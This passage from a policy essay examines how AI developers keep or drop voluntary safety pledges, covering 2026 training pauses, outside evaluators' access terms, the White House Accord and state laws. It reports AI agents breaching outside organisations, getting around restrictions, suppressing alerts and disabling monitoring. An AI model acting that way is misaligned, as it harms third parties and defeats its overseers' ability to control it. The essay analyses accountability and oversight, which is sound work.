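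Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He thought the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. He also wrote that a large voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had hoped company policies would become a minimum standard for regulation or, if the political will was lacking, at least the best protection available.

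Critics answered that the public had been told something else. An earlier description of such commitments said that, if needed, "we will delay AI deployment and/or development" until safeguards were ready, and it would be strange to read that as making an exception if rivals carried on. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate a policy that cut into returns. Gallagher accepts part of Anthropic's case, arguing that the policy failed because it bound only Anthropic, but concludes that everyone needs binding standards.

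Karnofsky identifies a weakness in any promise that takes effect only when the company itself decides a threshold has been crossed. Dropping the pause relieves the pressure on that decision, but letting an outside body make the decision would also have relieved it and kept the promise intact. Kaplan's argument is stronger if rivals would have ignored a pause, and weaker if they were watching Anthropic for a reason to relax their own rules.

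The retreat cost Anthropic little with its graders. The Future of Life Institute criticised it but did not lower the company's grade.

### The other pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from their pledges, and that some companies now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios notes that the panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who are seriously worried about advanced AI, so a different panel might have used milder words. Anyone can still check the changes by comparing the old and new pledges.

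Even if a company doesn't weaken its pledge, someone must have the power to carry it out. The institute found it unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' agreement. It also urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule their safety advisers.

By mid-2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each made this conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time, on identical terms that others could verify. This resembles the reassurance example, in which Alder would test if it could be confident that Birch would too. But a company gives up nothing by promising to stop when everyone else does if nobody expects that to happen, and the companies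 had not defined what would start or end a pause.

Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He cited the rise in participation, from almost no interest at first to five of the nine companies. He has an obvious interest in making this claim, and answering a questionnaire is much easier for a company than pausing. His reviewers also reported the retreat in that same edition.

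### When developers did pause

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training, at considerable cost, after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The dates below come from OpenAI's incident report and its *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Reuters, Axios, the Associated Press, Anadolu Agency and the Press Trust of India.

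| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack on its systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks; its largest planned run stays on hold until 28 August |
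| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks |
| By 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI |
| 20 September | OpenAI stops a training run after an agent gets around its restrictions |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involves tools |
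| 28 September | Reuters relays a report that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 30 September | A Federal Trade Commission official confirms an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others |

These steps went much further than publishing a model card late. They also count somewhat against the argument that competition keeps a company from stopping alone, since neither company waited for its rivals. But the pauses were partial, and the summer ones lasted only weeks, whereas Anthropic's old pledge could have required a halt until the safeguards were built.

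Developers were probably responding mainly to the incidents themselves. A developer whose agents attack strangers has good reason to stop training them even if nobody else finds out, because the next attack could be worse. OpenAI did not need an outsider to point out the problem when it stopped the affected run in September because of what an agent had done, or when it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

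Exposure may still have influenced what developers did, particularly in July. Hugging Face made the attack public four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were likely behind it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter quiet. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI's bad publicity may have led Anthropic to check its records or disclose sooner, much as OSHA's press releases seem to have made nearby employers more careful. The order of events is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

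The effect of official inquiries is harder to determine. Hawley's began after the summer pauses, so it can't have caused them, but it may have influenced what OpenAI did later in September. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry became public only at the end of that month, but Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If the companies knew about it, legal risk could have affected every decision in the table.

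To separate these causes, a researcher would need records that only the companies have, showing when each one decided to pause and whether it then expected the incident to become public. If a company ordered a pause while it still thought the incident was secret, that would be evidence against exposure as the cause.

### How the responses compare

| Case | Who exposed it | What the company did | Response |
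|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's overdue framework, May 2025 | The Midas Project | Published it in August | Ignored, then corrected late |
| xAI's 50% limit, August 2025 | AI Lab Watch, using xAI's own figures | Gave no known reply and dropped the limit in June 2026 | Ignored, then rewritten |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro report, March 2025 | Fortune, then British legislators | Published a card about three weeks after release and denied a breach | Corrected late and disputed |
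| Deep Think update, February 2026 | The Midas Project | Cited existing tests, then additional ones | Disputed |
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards, February 2026 | The Midas Project, using OpenAI's own report | Called its wording ambiguous | Disputed |
| Pause pledges of four developers, by June 2026 | Anthropic itself, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers | Weakened or dropped them | Rewritten |
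| OpenAI's agent incidents, July to September 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Paused training and shelved a release | Corrected |
| Anthropic's agent incidents, disclosed July 2026 | Anthropic | Paused its riskier training | Corrected |

In the first five cases, the only corrections the companies made were to publish missing documents. This takes little work and, once the model is out, no longer delays anything. Where a correction would have meant holding back a model or adding safeguards, the company disputed the charge or said nothing. The more demanding corrections all followed incidents in which agents had harmed outsiders or got around their restrictions. An audience seems more likely to act when there is an identifiable victim than when a number in a model card is too high, though the companies also had more to fear from those incidents for reasons unrelated to any audience.

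Eight cases are too few to estimate how often exposure succeeds, especially as the same few companies and watchdogs appear repeatedly. They do show that exposure by a nonprofit or a journalist is sometimes not enough, even when the evidence comes from the company's own documents. They are much weaker evidence about deterrence in general, because a list of exposed breaches omits those that the fear of exposure prevented. For example, it would omit a developer that delayed a release to finish a test because it expected The Midas Project to notice.

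## What can outside monitors of AI developers see, and who acts on it?

Watchdogs read xAI's published documents and noticed that the company had exceeded its own limit on dishonesty. They can't find a breach this way if a company never writes about it. In 2026 several developers began giving outsiders internal access, which should raise the chance of detecting a breach (q in the inequality for Alder). But better detection deters a company only if the findings reach someone with power over it.

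### Which promises an outsider can check

| Promise | What an outsider can see | What takes inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework or model report | Whether it exists and when it came out | Whether its contents are true |
| Test new models for dangerous abilities | The results the company publishes | Results it left out, and how hard the testers tried |
| Add safeguards once a model crosses a threshold | How the public version responds to attacks | Whether the company judged the threshold honestly |
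| Protect model weights | Almost nothing until a theft becomes public | Access records and the results of break-in tests |
| Control the models it uses internally | Almost nothing until an agent harms an outsider | Activity logs, monitoring alerts and staff |
| Pause if it can't make a model safe | A missing release, with no reason given | Training records and the decision itself |

The promises outsiders can check most easily are mostly about paperwork. But Apollo Research points out that some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model arise while the company is using it internally, often long before release. Those risks depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every copy of the model and what staff do after an alert.

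Inside access helps only with the parts of the company that a monitor is allowed to inspect. METR's first assessment at OpenAI, for example, covers one large training run. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but a problem in another run would be outside the assessment's scope.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The broadest inspection so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It worked in four steps:

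1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which unpublished facts about itself METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report, sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

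The companies had no right to approve the public report, although earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. METR assessed how each company used AI over a period, so it can repeat the assessment without waiting for a new model. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising for this kind of risk than a single assessment when a model comes out.

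METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies have given it access and tokens, the units they use to measure use of their models. Taking no payment removes one of the incentives that led auditors in Gujarat to file false reports. But METR still depends on the companies for access, and it acknowledges that this affected the design.

Any company could withdraw without METR telling the public, as long as it did so before approving the disclosure of its information. Suppose five companies take part, METR finds a serious fault at one, and that company withdraws before approving disclosure. Readers would see a report on four companies and might never learn that there had been a fifth. METR's published findings could therefore be skewed by which companies chose to stay.

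Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR noted this only if it considered the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were left out without a note. It rarely pushed back on redactions. It also omitted some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. A reader commented below the summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That may be less true after a scandal, when a company badly needs someone credible to vouch for it.

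METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' safety. This probably made it easier for them to take part, but it weakens deterrence. Similarly, banks could hardly use a grey list that described weaknesses in several countries but didn't identify the worst one. The report was a pilot risk assessment, and METR says it did not design the exercise to provide robust accountability.

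### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI laboratories, and Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic has since done more to carry out the idea.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving such access. Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that an evaluator can examine this material and give the public its conclusions. Six METR employees now have office space and company computers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

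Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and METR is the only one in the highest tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

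OpenAI's November agreements are more restrictive. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. Apollo also has a team of six.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data and records for agreed questions |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
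| Publication | No prior approval | Two public reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| Explaining the gaps | METR can describe redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions |

One of Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, bars it from publishing what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a team had skipped a safety test, a refusal could make readers suspicious, but they wouldn't learn what the engineer had said.

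Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". He had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

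OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they were assessing. Narrow access may well be enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether training rewarded a model for subverting human control. But assessors with narrow access are much less likely to uncover a broken promise that nobody thought to ask about. METR's remit at Anthropic comes closer to checking promises because it includes incidents and safety practices, but no law obliges Anthropic to continue the arrangement.

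Some evaluators also have business ties to the company they assess. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. But it pays Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's fees. Even so, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the lab.

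In its work at OpenAI, Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work. Such work could make models safer without the public learning whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

### What developers tell one another

AI developers understand their competitors' technology better than almost any campaign group does. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to misuse them, and capabilities that could endanger the public. If one member discovers a trick that defeats its safeguards, it can warn the others before attackers try it on them.

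This exchange helps companies fix shared problems, but it isn't designed to show whether they keep their promises. Members can learn about a dangerous technique without learning whether Birch completed its thirty days of testing. The details also stay mostly among the members, so customers and journalists can't act on them. Members have good reason to keep them secret, since publicly describing a working attack would help people use it.

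Competition law limits what the members can agree to. If Alder and Birch promise each other to wait thirty days before every release, a court might treat that as an agreement between rivals to delay their products. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to "pace" development. It might be safer for an independent body to collect each company's test records and tell the others only whether that company had kept its own published promise. This would give Alder the reassurance it needs without revealing Birch's release plans, although lawyers would still have to approve the arrangement.

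### The OECD's registry

The OECD runs a public registry for the Hiroshima Process, through which the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Organisations that choose to take part answer a common set of questions, including how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes their answers.

Twenty organisations filed in the first round, in April 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu and NTT. The common questions make their answers easier to compare than statements on twenty separate websites. But the OECD does not grade the answers or inspect the companies, and much of the material is descriptive, so two companies can answer the same question without giving readers anything to measure.

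The number of participants in the OECD's registry doesn't give a compliance rate, because there is no fixed list of organisations that promised to file. METR and the WTO do have such lists, so METR can name the Seoul signatories with no framework and the WTO can count the governments that failed to report their subsidies. An AI developer missing from the OECD's registry may never have volunteered. The OECD could make absences more informative if it asked companies to commit to filing every year and listed those that stopped.

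### The White House Accord, clause by clause

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. CNA reported that the White House announced deadlines for each layer on 3 December.

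| Layer | What the company undertakes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
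| Board committee | Receive reports from both teams and the auditor, and make sure the company fixes faults | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord's dates make it easier to check than the 2023 promise to "work toward" sharing information. By January, anyone should be able to ask each company for its auditor's name. Audit quality will be harder to judge. According to Business Standard, the Accord contains no common testing method yet, though the companies plan to agree on standards and best practices at regular meetings.

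Each company picks its own auditor, since the Accord doesn't provide for a common one appointed by the government. Factories in Gujarat also picked their own auditors before the audit experiment, and those auditors lied. An AI auditor with a reputation to protect may be more honest, but the company it audits will still decide whether to renew its contract. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so it could profit from stricter rules. California has begun to address the problem with laws, signed in October, that create a process for validating AI auditors.

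The auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish it. If an auditor finds, for example, that Alder's monitoring misses a third of its internal agents, the committee is supposed to make sure that Alder fixes the fault. If the committee doesn't, the Accord sets out no further step, and customers, rivals and lawmakers may never hear of the finding.

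A board can act forcefully on a monitor's findings, as Philadelphia Electric's did when it forced out the company's top managers over the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. But the government regulator had already ordered that plant to shut down. An AI company's directors may be more tempted to accept a risk if fixing the fault would delay a profitable model.

The government could eventually add stronger consequences by turning the measures into law. The Accord allows that this may make sense over time, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same ideas, according to Crowell & Moring. Until then, the White House can praise or embarrass a signatory. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and has resisted new safety rules, so companies may not expect much punishment from him.

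### When a broken promise counts as deception

A voluntary promise can become legally enforceable if the company misleads people about keeping it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It considers whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and whether it is important enough to affect their choices.

If Alder's website promises thirty days of outside testing but Alder allows only ten, the FTC could argue that Alder is deceiving customers. Alder might answer that nobody chose its chatbot because of those tests. The FTC usually presumes that an explicit claim matters to customers, but a case based on a vague pledge to act responsibly would be harder to make.

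The first penalty may be only an order to stop. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about the privacy of their information. Facebook settled without a fine but accepted an order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken that order. A deception charge can therefore lead to a large financial penalty for a promise that originally had none, though in Facebook's case this took eight years.

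The threat of a deception case deters companies from breaking a promise more than from changing it. If Alder rewords its promise before it shortens the tests, its page no longer makes a false claim. Fear of such a case may even encourage companies to weaken or remove promises they might not keep.

The FTC has not said that its current inquiry into AI companies concerns broken safety commitments. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to keep the United States ahead in AI. That role gives him a close view of the companies but may make him reluctant to slow them down.

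California is already taking a similar approach. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI for allegedly creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents were escaping. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged practices.

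OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack. No court has yet decided whether its statements were deceptive.

The suit could also make companies less open. The attorney general cites OpenAI's own disclosure that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company that sees this may tell evaluators less or insist on more redactions. The WTO avoids this problem by barring the use of its policy reviews in disputes. A similar protection for everything an AI evaluator finds would go too far, because a company could then protect itself from prosecution by inviting an evaluator in. Lawmakers could instead reduce penalties for companies that disclose problems promptly and honestly.

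### Laws that put fines behind safety frameworks

California's Senate Bill 53 goes further than the law on deception because it directly requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, so the state learns about some conduct that outside monitors can't see. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken commitments unnoticed.

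The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation may be too small to deter a leading developer. In the earlier example, Alder gains $10 million from one early release, so a single $1 million fine would leave it $9 million ahead even if California always caught it. Bad publicity or fines for several violations could make the total cost much larger.

The European Union can impose heavier penalties. Under the AI Act, it can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Alder had a turnover of $2 billion, the maximum fine would be $60 million. With a 90 per cent chance of detection and a 30 per cent chance that the regulator imposes the full fine, Alder's expected loss would be 0.9 × 0.3 × 60 = $16.2 million, more than its gain. This is an upper estimate, because a regulator would often impose less than the maximum.

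Illinois has added safety audits, as Crowell & Moring notes. Audits mainly make violations more likely to be detected, while larger fines increase what a developer loses once caught. A state that required audits but ignored the results would make the same mistake Gujarat originally did.

These laws also give companies a reason to separate their promises to the public from their promises to the regulator. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Critics say the compliance framework promises less, so the law's penalties for breaking a framework don't cover promises made only in the voluntary policy.

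Anthropic says its compliance framework describes how it meets its legal duties, while its voluntary policy sets out what it considers best practice, including measures that go beyond the law. This is a reasonable defence of having two documents, since a company that faced a fine for every ambitious promise might make fewer of them. But it doesn't address the criticism that the more demanding promises are the easiest to drop. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by specifying more of what a legal framework must contain, such as a minimum period of outside testing, so that a company couldn't choose a weaker standard for its binding document.
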